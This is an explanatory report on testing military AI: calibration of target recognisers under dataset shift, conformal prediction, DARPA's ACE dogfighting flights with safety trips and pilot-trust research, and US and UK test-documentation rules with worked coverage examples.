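The Air Force has had a tool for finding such gaps since August 2003, when the Air Force Research Laboratory released the software kit that Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross describe in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*. The recogniser had to give a probability that each radar image contained a target, and the kit compared these probabilities with the actual share of targets. This comparison made up half of the overall score. The other half measured how well the recogniser separated targets from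 everything else, which calibration alone does not guarantee. If 40 percent of images contain a target, a recogniser that answers 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot show which images contain one.

For a long time, most researchers tested new calibration methods only on images like those used to fit them, not on shifted data, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). This gap in testing was wider in work on overhead imagery. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on general-purpose models for satellite and aerial images and found no calibration measure in any of them.

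They then tested 16 image models on four collections of overhead pictures, with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur added. On clean pictures, average accuracy was 0.84 and ECE was typically below 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 0.15, and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the model. Accuracy was bound to fall because complete cloud hides everything beneath it, but a calibrated model's confidence would have fallen too. Almost every model became overconfident instead, and models trained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than those trained on ordinary photographs. The best-calibrated models on clean pictures were often not the best under cloud, so a buyer could not have used a clean test to pick the safest one.

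The usual repairs did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a single number, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. Lehmann and colleagues chose the number using clean images, as a developer normally would, and it did not work for cloudy ones. Averaging several models did not restore calibration either. A more elaborate statistical method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Having a person check the least confident answers also failed, because many wrong answers had high confidence. Motion blur did far less harm than cloud or noise. All three were simulated, so the size of the effect in real operations remains uncertain.

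### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Another remedy replaces the single label with a set of labels that has a known chance of containing the right one. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania explained this method, conformal prediction, at a 2022 workshop on AI for the Army, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises. With invented numbers, it works like this:

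1. Take any trained recogniser and choose a score for how badly a label fits an image. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the recogniser gives the label.
2. Gather labelled images that the developers did not use in training, say 999 of them, and compute this score for the correct label of each.
3. Sort the scores and find the threshold that 95 percent of them do not exceed. With 999 images this is the 950th score, because 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. Suppose it is 0.80.
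4. For each new image, keep every label that scores 0.80 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the recogniser gives a new image probabilities of 0.60 for "launcher", 0.30 for "truck" and 0.10 for "bus", the set contains "launcher" and "truck", so the analyst can see which two possibilities remain. The method does not require a good recogniser, but a poor one produces larger sets.

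But the 95 percent is an average over all cases. Roth warned that coverage could be zero for a group that makes up less than 5 percent of cases. If one image in 30 shows a rare launcher, the sets could omit the correct label for every launcher image and still meet the target. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each group, but each group needs enough labelled images, and some groups overlap, such as images taken in snow and images taken at night.

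The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the 999 used to set the threshold. Suppose engineers had set the threshold of 0.80 on oblique images and then used it on the 1,000 overhead images from the earlier example. Whenever the recogniser gives a wrong label 0.90, the correct label can have at most 0.10. Its score is then at least 0.90, which is above the threshold, so the set excludes it. The operator sees only the wrong label, with an apparent 95 percent guarantee, but the sets contain the correct label 25 percent of the time.

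A change in the mix of objects can break the guarantee even if the images look the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this by resampling a test set to make some classes more common, which caused coverage to miss its target. A military recogniser could have the same problem when a war begins and launchers replace trucks on the roads.

There are several repairs, each with a drawback. Engineers can collect labelled images from the new conditions and reset the threshold. On the overhead images, the new threshold would have to be so loose that most sets contained nearly every label, which would at least show that the recogniser was no use there. But anyone who has those labelled images can run the missing test directly. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to a family of shifts that the designers must specify in advance.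 Methods that guard against the worst possible shift tend to produce sets too large to be useful, according to *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025). Roth also presented a version that keeps adjusting its threshold and can tolerate unexpected shifts, but it needs the right answers while it is running, and in war those may arrive late or never.

### Alarms for unfamiliar images

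Engineers can also add an out-of-distribution detector, which raises a flag when an image differs too much from the training data. It is hard to decide which differences should count, because the detector may flag a known missile in unusual light as well as a new type of missile. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a benchmark for overhead images, shows that existing detectors perform worse when imaging conditions change and often flag known objects as unknown. These flags have some merit, since changed conditions are a good reason for doubt. But if a flag appears with every change of weather, operators will soon learn to ignore it, as they do other alarms that are usually wrong.

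Another problem is that drones carry little computing power. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared three open-source tools and found trade-offs between how well they detected a shift and how quickly they responded.

Some shifts need only a much simpler check than a detector. A radar operator always knows the viewing angle, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the nearest angle in the training library for each candidate vehicle and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The Air Force knew it had switched to a different sensor pointing almost straight down, so a rule of this kind would have caught the change before the first image arrived. It would not catch new camouflage or a modified launcher, because no sensor setting records them.

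### What the test record has to add

A confidence score doesn't show the conditions in which it was checked, so it counts as evidence only if the test record lists the conditions in which testers compared it with the truth and, for each one, how often answers at each confidence level were right. Air Force evaluators were working on part of this in the 1990s. *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997) proposed performance measures that make testers consider how the test data relate to the training data.

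For Simpson's program, the record would have had a good entry for the first sensor and, until the test, a blank for the second. That blank should have been reason enough for an operator not to rely on a confidence of 0.9 there. Two sensors, two angles, and one missile or several make eight combinations. Simpson described results for two of them, and testing some of the other six would have shown which change caused the failure. Counting how many combinations a test contains is the basis of what testers call combinatorial coverage.

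Testers also need to record how many images each figure is based on. If a recogniser was right on 18 of the 20 images it labelled with 0.9 confidence, its true accuracy when it reports that confidence could plausibly be between 68 and 99 percent.

Inside the validated envelope, a confidence score that has passed such a check is useful for dividing up work. Suppose a recogniser labels 1,000 images a day, 800 at a confidence of 0.95 and 200 at 0.6, in conditions where testers found it well calibrated. It will make about 40 errors in the first group and 80 in the second. Analysts who review only the 200 doubtful images can find about two-thirds of the errors by looking at a fifth of the images. Whether the other 40 errors are acceptable depends on what the unit does with the labels. If fog comes in and nobody has tested the recogniser in fog, the screen may still show 0.95 and 0.6, but the unit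 no longer has any basis for deciding which images to skip.

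## Measuring pilots' trust in an AI-flown fighter

General Simpson compared a program's confidence with its accuracy, but he did not say how much its users trusted it. The research agency DARPA set out to measure that trust in pilots while software flew their aircraft. Its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, begun in 2019, was meant to let software fly dogfights, which are close-range turning fights between aircraft, while the pilot on board directed the wider battle. A pilot who keeps looking up to check on the software cannot direct that battle.

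DARPA's *ACE* web page lists methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" among the programme's goals. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because a pilot who trusts the software more than is justified needs to trust it less.

### From simulation to a real F-16

DARPA first tested whether software could dogfight at all. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest, which their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran, in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams built AI agents to fly simulated F-16s. In August 2020, the winning agent, from Heron Systems, fought a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five rounds, mostly with accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft first met.

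DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had "perfect state information", meaning that the simulation gave them exact data about the fight. A real fighter has to rely on imperfect sensors. Five wins over one pilot under the simulated conditions were little evidence of how the agent would do in a real aircraft.

DARPA (2020) planned to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then, in 2023, to full-size ones. Colonel Javorsek, who managed ACE at the time, called the move out of simulation a critical test because earlier AI systems had come to depend on quirks of their simulators (Aerospace Testing International, *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*). The programme ultimately skipped the small aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that this saved a year or more because a suitable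 full-size aircraft, the X-62A, was available. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers at the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft.

AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which supplied some of the agents. ACE's agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over as ACE's manager, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the contractors, gives an example. Pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and they suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added this constraint to the agent's training, and the company reports that the agent immediately became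 safer and more precise.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the testers started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with the jets flying nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance they would cover in just over a second if that was their closing speed.

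In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, sometimes revising it within a day. Quick repairs are good engineering, but they make the flights harder to use as a test record because evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

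### What kept the aircraft safe

The X-62A's main protection was a safety system that engineers had proved in the late 1990s and did not change for ACE. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers call this kind of automatic protection runtime assurance. The original flight computer also keeps running alongside the test software, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*.

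Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every flight as low risk. Gray justifiably trusted the safety trips, which had been in use for more than two decades, rather than the agents. That record would not justify trusting the same agent in an aircraft without the trips.

Testers also checked whether the agents themselves obeyed the rules, which required them to stay within the aircraft's limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, follow the training rules for combat, and take shots only from permitted positions with a clear line of fire. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop gives the number of automatic trips, which would also have taken control from the agent.

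Even if no pilot or safety trip had taken over on any of the 21 flights, and the software had never changed, the true chance of a takeover could still be as high as 13 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence. Javorsek raised this problem in his 2022 slides by comparing fighters with self-driving cars. He put the distance needed to prove a car at least as trustworthy as a human driver at 275 million miles, then asked how many flight hours the Air Force had and listed "current test assets" as "1? 2?"

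The flights did not lead to AI being generally cleared to fly fighters. Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The X-62A flew as an experiment, with a qualified person ready to take over.

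### What officials published and withheld

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the dogfights without saying who won. Officials refused to give reporters the win-loss ratio, citing "national security", and Hefron said that asking who won missed some of the nuance of the testing. Hefron's point is partly fair, because the flights were mainly about safety, and the result of a fight doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules. But without the score, the number of fights and the starting positions, outsiders have no evidence of how well the agent fights.

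Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, hinted at the results in December 2023. Just after a DARPA briefing on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, he said, "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is unclear whether he meant the September flights or simulations. How DARPA structured the test also matters, because the agents in 2020 benefited from perfect information. Kendall has said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, a multibillion-dollar programme to build autonomous drones. Officials who saw the results may have had good grounds for that decision, but nobody else can check.

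More recent flights have addressed one weakness of the 2020 contest. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports a total of 27 completed intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. This is good evidence that an agent can work from a real sensor. However, calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts, and intercepting one jet is simpler than a dogfight.

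In a parallel programme that month, the school flew an agent from an outside supplier and tested stricter safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. Two months earlier, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) had reported on software for dodging missiles, again flown with test pilots on board who could disengage it. All these results concern what the machine can do, and research on pilots' trust has appeared separately, mostly in academic journals and conference slides.

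### How researchers measured pilots' trust

ACE's researchers started measuring trust in an L-29, a two-seat training jet at the University of Iowa, before any agent had flown the X-62A. A safety pilot in the front seat made the control movements that an AI had generated, so it seemed to the test pilot in the back that the AI was flying. The test pilot worked on a battle-management task and could disengage the AI. Aerospace Testing International reports that one major measure was the time per disengagement, which Javorsek compared to the miles per disengagement that makers of self-driving cars record. The researchers also tracked the direction of the test pilot's head and eyes to measure how much time the pilot spent watching the AI and how much on the task.

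Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report an experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. They recorded disengagements, how often pilots cross-checked the autonomy, and mental workload, and compared these with the pilots' own ratings of their trust. They concluded that these measures could indicate trust in real time. But they left sorting the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust to future work, so the experiment could not show whether the pilots' trust was justified.

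Each way of measuring trust has a weakness. Questionnaires are cheap, and the longer ones can show why somebody trusts a system. But they capture only what people are aware of, and Razin and Alexander count more than 60, of very uneven quality. Physiological signs such as heart rate can be measured without interrupting the pilot, but a hard turn or a dangerous opponent may also make a pilot's heart race. Behaviour is closest to what matters in combat, since it shows whether people accept the machine's output, check it or override it. Still, a pilot may leave the AI in control only because there is no time to take over. Razin and Alexander recommend using several methods together.

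In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tried all three methods in an F-16 simulator. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, each commanded four simulated drones searching for air defences. In every mission, a tablet showed the system's confidence that each of five contacts was a real target and not a decoy. Participants could follow this advice or first check the readings from individual drones. The experimenters decided in advance which advice would be wrong, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

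On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions with good or initially good advice and 2.37 in the two with bad or initially bad advice. But people were slow to notice a change. When the first three recommendations were right and the last two wrong, trust did not differ significantly from trust in a mission where all five were right. Scielzo and Lin concluded that early accuracy anchors trust. But part of the difference in average trust could be expected anyway, because the mission with initially good advice had three correct recommendations and the one with initially bad advice had only two. The physiological results were weaker. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wrist sensors, and the remaining heart-rate data showed only a small change around the time pilots learned whether they had been right.

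### Following the machine when it is wrong

Even perfect data on how often people follow a machine would not show whether their trust is justified. Suppose two operators work with an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that overriding it always corrects a wrong answer and spoils a right one.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right (80 cases) | 76 | 72 |
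| Followed the AI when it was wrong (20 cases) | 18 | 4 |
| Followed the AI in total | 94 | 76 |
| Overrode the AI in total | 6 | 24 |
| Final result was right | 76 + 2 = 78 | 72 + 16 = 88 |

Operator A "trusts" the AI more, but A's team does worse than B's, and slightly worse than the AI alone, which would be right in 80 of the 100 cases. A hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones, following 95 percent of the good answers and 90 percent of the bad. B follows 90 percent of the good answers and 20 percent of the bad. If each case lasted a minute, A would go about 17 minutes between disengagements and B about four, so a tester who measured success by time between disengagements would prefer A.

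To tell justified trust from blind trust, testers have to record separately what people did when the machine was right and when it was wrong. They therefore need to know the correct answer in every case, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in war.

The example favors B, because taking over from an AI in the middle of a dogfight may not save the fight. Suppose that overriding a right answer always makes it wrong, but overriding a wrong one corrects it only with probability q. A's team is then right 76 + 2q times and B's 72 + 16q times. B's team does better than A's if q is above 0.29, and better than the AI alone if q is above 0.5. Kendall thinks human reactions are too slow for this kind of fight: "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". If he is right, q is close to zero, and both operators would do better if they never intervened. The pilot would have to decide before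 the fight whether to hand over control, based on how the AI had performed in tests under similar conditions.

Glenn Taylor of SoarTech, a company that worked on trust for ACE, makes this comparison between pilot and machine explicit in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022). His definition uses three probabilities: the agent's chance of success, the pilot's chance of success flying by hand, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance. A pilot overtrusts the agent if the estimate is higher than the pilot's own chance but the agent's true chance is lower, and undertrusts it if the reverse holds.

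Suppose a pilot would win 60 percent of fights and believes the agent would win 80 percent. If the agent would really win 50 percent, the pilot overtrusts it and will wrongly leave it in control. If the agent would win 70 percent, the pilot's estimate is still too high but leads to the right choice, so this definition does not count it as overtrust. The three probabilities also have to be worked out separately for each situation, because an agent may be better than the pilot head-on and worse when an enemy is behind it.

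SoarTech built displays to help pilots make this judgement. In a virtual cockpit, one indicator showed whether the agent classed its position as offensive or defensive, and another showed its chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the first useful. The second was hard to compute, and a wrong figure could mislead a pilot, as the target recogniser's 90 percent could mislead an analyst. Taylor wanted a third party to calculate the chance of winning from the agent's past performance in similar situations, which would in effect show the pilot the agent's test record. He also warned that a system for calibrating trust must sometimes lower its user's trust in the machine.

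ACE's published work does not compare pilots' trust with what the agents could do. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes that comparison as the step after the first phase. DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later in 2023, but its April 2024 announcement of the dogfights included no measurements of trust. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), the most recent study with ACE funding, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between watching the autonomy and doing other tasks. With it, pilots performed their tasks better, felt less mental strain and trusted the autonomy more. The rise in trust is good only if the autonomy was reliable enough to justify it.

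Karen Feigh's research group at Georgia Tech found that when it showed people what information a machine had about the world, they trusted the machine less and became better at spotting its errors. A developer trying to increase trust would have removed that display. Razin and Alexander caution that explanations can also overload operators, and that people are sometimes reassured simply because a system offers explanations, whether or not they are accurate.

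### Whether testers should measure trust at all

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) supports the Pentagon in this work. According to Mezzacappa and colleagues, it aims to help ensure that AI systems are safe, reliable and trustworthy before they reach government users in critical situations. It studies how systems interact with each other and with people. Its name implies that trust is something for testers to measure, which is disputed.

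Razin and Alexander argue that testers cannot assess trust, or even trustworthiness, apart from the particular people who will use a system, and that one assessment is not enough because trust changes as people gain experience, and AI systems change too. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes trust rising and falling in this way, based on more than 200 hours of flight tests. In the study by Scielzo and Lin, the pilots were more inclined to trust technology in general than the people with little or no flying experience, so testing only one group could mislead developers about the other. The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so the difference may not come from flying.

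One could argue that testers should certify how well a machine performs and leave trust to the people who train its users. Testers know how to measure performance in stated conditions, while trust varies from person to person and the methods for measuring it are immature. Testers responsible for users' trust may also feel pressure to raise it. And this division of labour has worked for ordinary aircraft, which squadrons trusted because the Air Force's testers had approved them.

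But the Army divided the work this way with Patriot, and nobody tested whether soldiers could catch the computer's mistakes. Similarly, a certificate stating that the AI is right 80 percent of the time would be accurate for both operators, but it would not show that one operator gets 78 cases right with the AI and the other gets 88.

The reply is right that performance comes first, since testers cannot tell good reliance from bad until they know when the machine was wrong. They should then test the machine with its intended users and judge the team by its results. Questionnaires and eye tracking can help explain why operator A accepts so many wrong answers, but a high trust score should not count towards passing the test. Trainers would then know which mistakes users tend to miss. Razin and Alexander also want training to teach users the limits found in testing, so the two positions are closer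 than they appear.

Such tests need many machine errors. With 20 errors, as in the example, operator B's true rate of following wrong answers could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. Twenty errors are enough to tell B from A, but not to tell a good operator from a mediocre one. An AI that is right 99 percent of the time would make only about 20 errors in 2,000 cases. Testers can plant extra errors in a simulator, as Scielzo and Lin did, but people who see a machine fail often will watch it more closely than they would in the field, where it rarely fails.

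## How official guidance tells testers to record a system's limits

Under current American guidance, testers should gather evidence on whether people catch a machine's mistakes and whether their trust matches its performance. This evidence was missing for Patriot and ACE. Testers should also describe in writing a system's data, test conditions and known weaknesses. Alexander had warned in Pentagon slides in 2023 that the armed services might field AI before testers could define adequate tests for it.

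### The Pentagon's documents

In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced frameworks for planning AI tests. They cover the model by itself, with its users, and inside a larger system, as well as the whole system under realistic mission conditions.

The US Department of Defense followed in December with binding rules for operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve any exception for programmes the director oversees.

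The US Department of Defense gave developmental testers non-binding advice in two guidebooks. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September and covers machines that act physically without a person in continuous control.

These documents do not fully cover some kinds of AI. As issued, the manual excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward often used for game-playing and dogfighting agents. The AI guidebook defers most of its guidance on both to future editions. The autonomy guidebook omits decision aids that do not physically act. The manual and the autonomy guidebook therefore do not cover a planning assistant built on a language model, and the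 AI guidebook covers it only briefly.

### What testers have to write down

The documentation starts with two short forms that developers fill in. A data card records a dataset's source, when and why it was collected, how it was processed, and its known flaws. A model card records a model's intended uses, its results in various conditions, and its shortcomings. The manual requires every programme's test strategy to include both, although elsewhere it requires programme managers to develop them only "as necessary".

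The manual also separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and tune it with another. They share a third with the testers, so that both sides measure the model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must contain no examples from the other three, because developers who have seen the test images can tune a model to them, even unintentionally. It must also include conditions that were missing from the training data.

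Choosing those new examples takes judgement. The AI guidebook warns that if they are too similar to the training data, the results will not apply to unfamiliar conditions in use. If they are too different, the model may fail and the testers will learn little.

For operational tests, the manual requires testers to define the full range of conditions in which troops will use the system, collect evidence, and explain why they expect a certain level of performance across that range. They must also describe how well the data cover the expected conditions and identify any synthetic data.

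The AI guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because a learned model may fail at scattered points in the middle of its normal range.

This weakens a standard method called design of experiments, in which testers choose a limited number of test points and use statistics to estimate performance between them. The guidebook warns that the method tends to make learned systems look more predictable than they are. It recommends adding adversarial searches, in which testers use the result of each test to choose the next one, to find failures between the planned points.

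Under the manual, testers must also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and respond in time. The CDAO frameworks, as the AI guidebook summarises them, list 13 human topics, including "boundary awareness", or how well users know the system's limits, and the quality of training. Testers should assess training with representative troops, not with engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

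Slides by Singh (2025) show why tests should include users. Singh compared several ways of combining a person and an AI to deal with improvised explosive devices. Changing only the person's role altered the results significantly, although the AI's technical performance stayed the same. A model card could have been accurate for every arrangement without showing which would work best.

Documentation continues after a system is fielded. Under the manual, programme managers set criteria that trigger further testing, and test plans must track each version of the model and its data.

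### How much testing is enough

Alexander's slides listed "defining test adequacy" for AI as a research priority in 2023. The manual addresses this only in part. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the combinations of features in the test data match those in the operating environment, but it sets no minimum for either.

The AI guidebook acknowledges that testers generally lack measures of how well a dataset matches the conditions of use, so expert judgement "will likely have to suffice" early in development. When the guidebook was published, the Pentagon had issued no official guidance on how to meet its requirement to validate training data. CDAO also had no ready-made measures of how an AI's explanations affect its users, or of emergent behaviour, which is unplanned behaviour that arises when parts of a system interact.

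Riskier uses need stronger evidence, which is a good reason not to set a single number. But without one, each programme has to negotiate what counts as adequate, and its managers have schedules to meet, so independent testers need enough staff and authority to insist on more tests.

### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is wider in scope and applies to every defence project that includes AI. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. But its cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still being developed. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

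The ministry gives its staff a template model card. Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains detailed guidance, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a research tool created with the ministry's laboratory, Dstl. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the requirements of Part 1 and examines the practical difficulties of applying them. The law firm Burges Salmon concludes from an industry handbook based on the directive that suppliers need evidence about whole systems as well as scores for models, and that they have to keep this evidence up to date.

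Britain's test strategy is even less binding. The page that introduces it, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Advantage Through Evaluation (FATE)* (2024), presents it as a basis for consultation and does not commit the ministry to its initiatives. The ministry's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, describes testing as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence that equipment is safe and fit for purpose.

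In general safety guidance dated September 2026, which is not specific to AI, the UK Ministry of Defence (2026) says a safety case should address the equipment's proposed operating envelope from the concept and design stages. The American manual explains in more detail what testers should do with an AI system's data.

### Counting the conditions

Take a new invented example, a detector that marks military vehicles in aerial images. Its testers expect four factors to matter:

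- terrain: desert, forest or city
- weather: clear, fog or snow
- viewing angle: oblique or overhead
- time: day or night

Each cell combines one value from each factor, such as forest, snow, oblique and day. There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cells.

A team could test 36 cells, but the number grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with three values each would make 59,049 cells. Testers therefore also count smaller combinations, such as pairs of values from two different factors. The detector has 37 pairs: nine of terrain and weather, six each of terrain and angle, terrain and time, weather and angle, and weather and time, and four of angle and time. The ten-factor system would have only 405 pairs.

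Combinatorial coverage is the fraction of possible combinations of a given number of conditions that appear in the test data. Kuhn, Mendoza and colleagues described the measure for ordinary software in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (2013). It builds on evidence from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) that software failures in several fields came from combinations of relatively few conditions. If that pattern holds, tests that cover all the small combinations will expose many faults. The pattern is less certain to hold as well for learned models, because they can fail at points that no simple combination describes.

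Suppose the detector's testers have images of clear desert and clear forest from both angles, by day and night. They have city images only from clear days, at an oblique angle. Their fog images show desert and forest, and their snow images show only forest, all by day and at an oblique angle. These images contain 28 of the 37 pairs, or 76 percent. The missing nine are:

- city with fog, snow, night or an overhead view
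- snow with desert, night or an overhead view
- fog with night or an overhead view

These pairs start the "never tested" list. Testers can remove a pair that could never occur, but all of these can occur, since snow falls on some deserts.

The 76 percent looks reassuring, but coverage falls as the combinations get larger:

| Combinations counted | Possible | In the test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
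| Single values | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Pairs | 37 | 28 | 76% |
| Triples | 60 | 31 | 52% |
| Complete cells | 36 | 12 | 33% |

A developer could truthfully claim that the test included every terrain, every type of weather, both angles and both times of day, even though 24 of the 36 cells were empty. A test that covered every pair of conditions could still have such gaps, because nine well-chosen images could contain all 37 pairs and leave 27 cells empty.

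Lanus, Freeman and colleagues adapted the measure to machine learning in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021). They count the combinations in one dataset that are missing from another, which gives a rough warning of distribution shift. For example, a unit that will use the detector in snowy forest, at both angles and at all hours, will meet 13 pairs of conditions. The test images lack two of these pairs, snow at night and snow from overhead. Those two are only 15 percent of the pairs, but their absence leaves three of the four cells in which the unit will work untested.

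### What the results can prove

Coverage shows only that an image exists, so the testers also need results for each condition. Suppose the detector finds 855 of 900 vehicles in clear weather (95 percent) and 30 of 100 in snow (30 percent). Its overall rate of 88.5 percent would meet a contract requirement of 85 percent overall, even though it misses seven of every ten vehicles in snow.

The clear-weather figure could also hide a weak cell, because it combines nine cells. If each contained 100 vehicles and all 45 misses occurred in the city, the detector would have found 55 percent of the vehicles there and every vehicle in the other eight cells.

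Splitting the results into cells exposes such weaknesses, but it leaves less evidence in each cell. If a detector misses vehicles at a rate p and the trials are independent, its chance of finding n vehicles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p to find the highest miss rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence. That rate is 9.5 percent after 30 trials without a miss and 1 percent after 300. Running 300 trials in each of the 36 cells would take 10,800 trials.

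The trials also have to be separate events. Thirty consecutive video frames of the same parked truck are closer to one trial than to 30.

Suppose the standard requires testers to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the detector finds at least 90 percent of vehicles. A cell with 95 finds in 100 narrowly fails, because a detector that found only 90 percent would do that well nearly 6 percent of the time. Nine such cells pooled together pass easily. But testers should pool them only if they have reason to think that the detector works in much the same way in all nine, and should show the separate results so that others can check. If they pool the nine clear-weather cells on these grounds, the record looks like this:

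| Conditions | Cells | Vehicles in test | Found | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, as tested | 9 | 900 | 855 | Good enough |
| Snow, forest, oblique, day | 1 | 100 | 30 | Not good enough |
| Fog, desert or forest, oblique, day | 2 | 24 | 24 | Too few trials to judge |
| All other combinations | 24 | 0 | – | Never tested |

The system found all 24 vehicles in fog, but that result still allows a miss rate of almost 12 percent. Until testers collect more images, users should treat fog much like an untested condition. If the two fog cells can be pooled, finding seven more vehicles without a miss would be more than enough to meet the standard.

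### Misses and false alarms

The record so far counts only misses. A detector that marked every patch of ground as a vehicle would never miss one, so testers need to count false alarms as well. They do this with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the system's answers with the truth. Suppose they run the detector on 1,000 scenes, of which 100 contain a vehicle:

| | Vehicle present | No vehicle |
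|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a vehicle | 80 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) |
| Detector reports nothing | 20 (false negatives) | 850 (true negatives) |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 93 percent, but a detector that never reported anything would score 90 percent. In the AI guidebook's more extreme example, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. Recall and precision are more informative here. Recall, the share of vehicles that the detector finds, is 80 percent. Precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 80 out of 130, or 62 percent.

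Engineers can raise recall by letting the detector report vehicles on weaker evidence. Suppose it then finds 95 vehicles and raises 185 false alarms. That means 15 fewer misses but 135 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. A unit searching for missile launchers, with analysts available to check every report, might accept the extra false alarms. If a report could lead quickly to an attack, a false alarm could kill civilians, so the stricter setting would be better.

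The right setting depends on the mission, so a standard score can lead developers to choose the wrong one. F1, a common score, combines precision and recall with equal weight. It is 0.70 for the stricter setting and 0.50 for the looser one, so a developer told to maximise F1 would choose the stricter setting even for the launcher search. Badly chosen incentives can also make a system too sensitive. The AI guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical-weapon alarm whose maker is rewarded for detecting every attack. Training then penalises misses so heavily that false alarms may make the alarm unusable.

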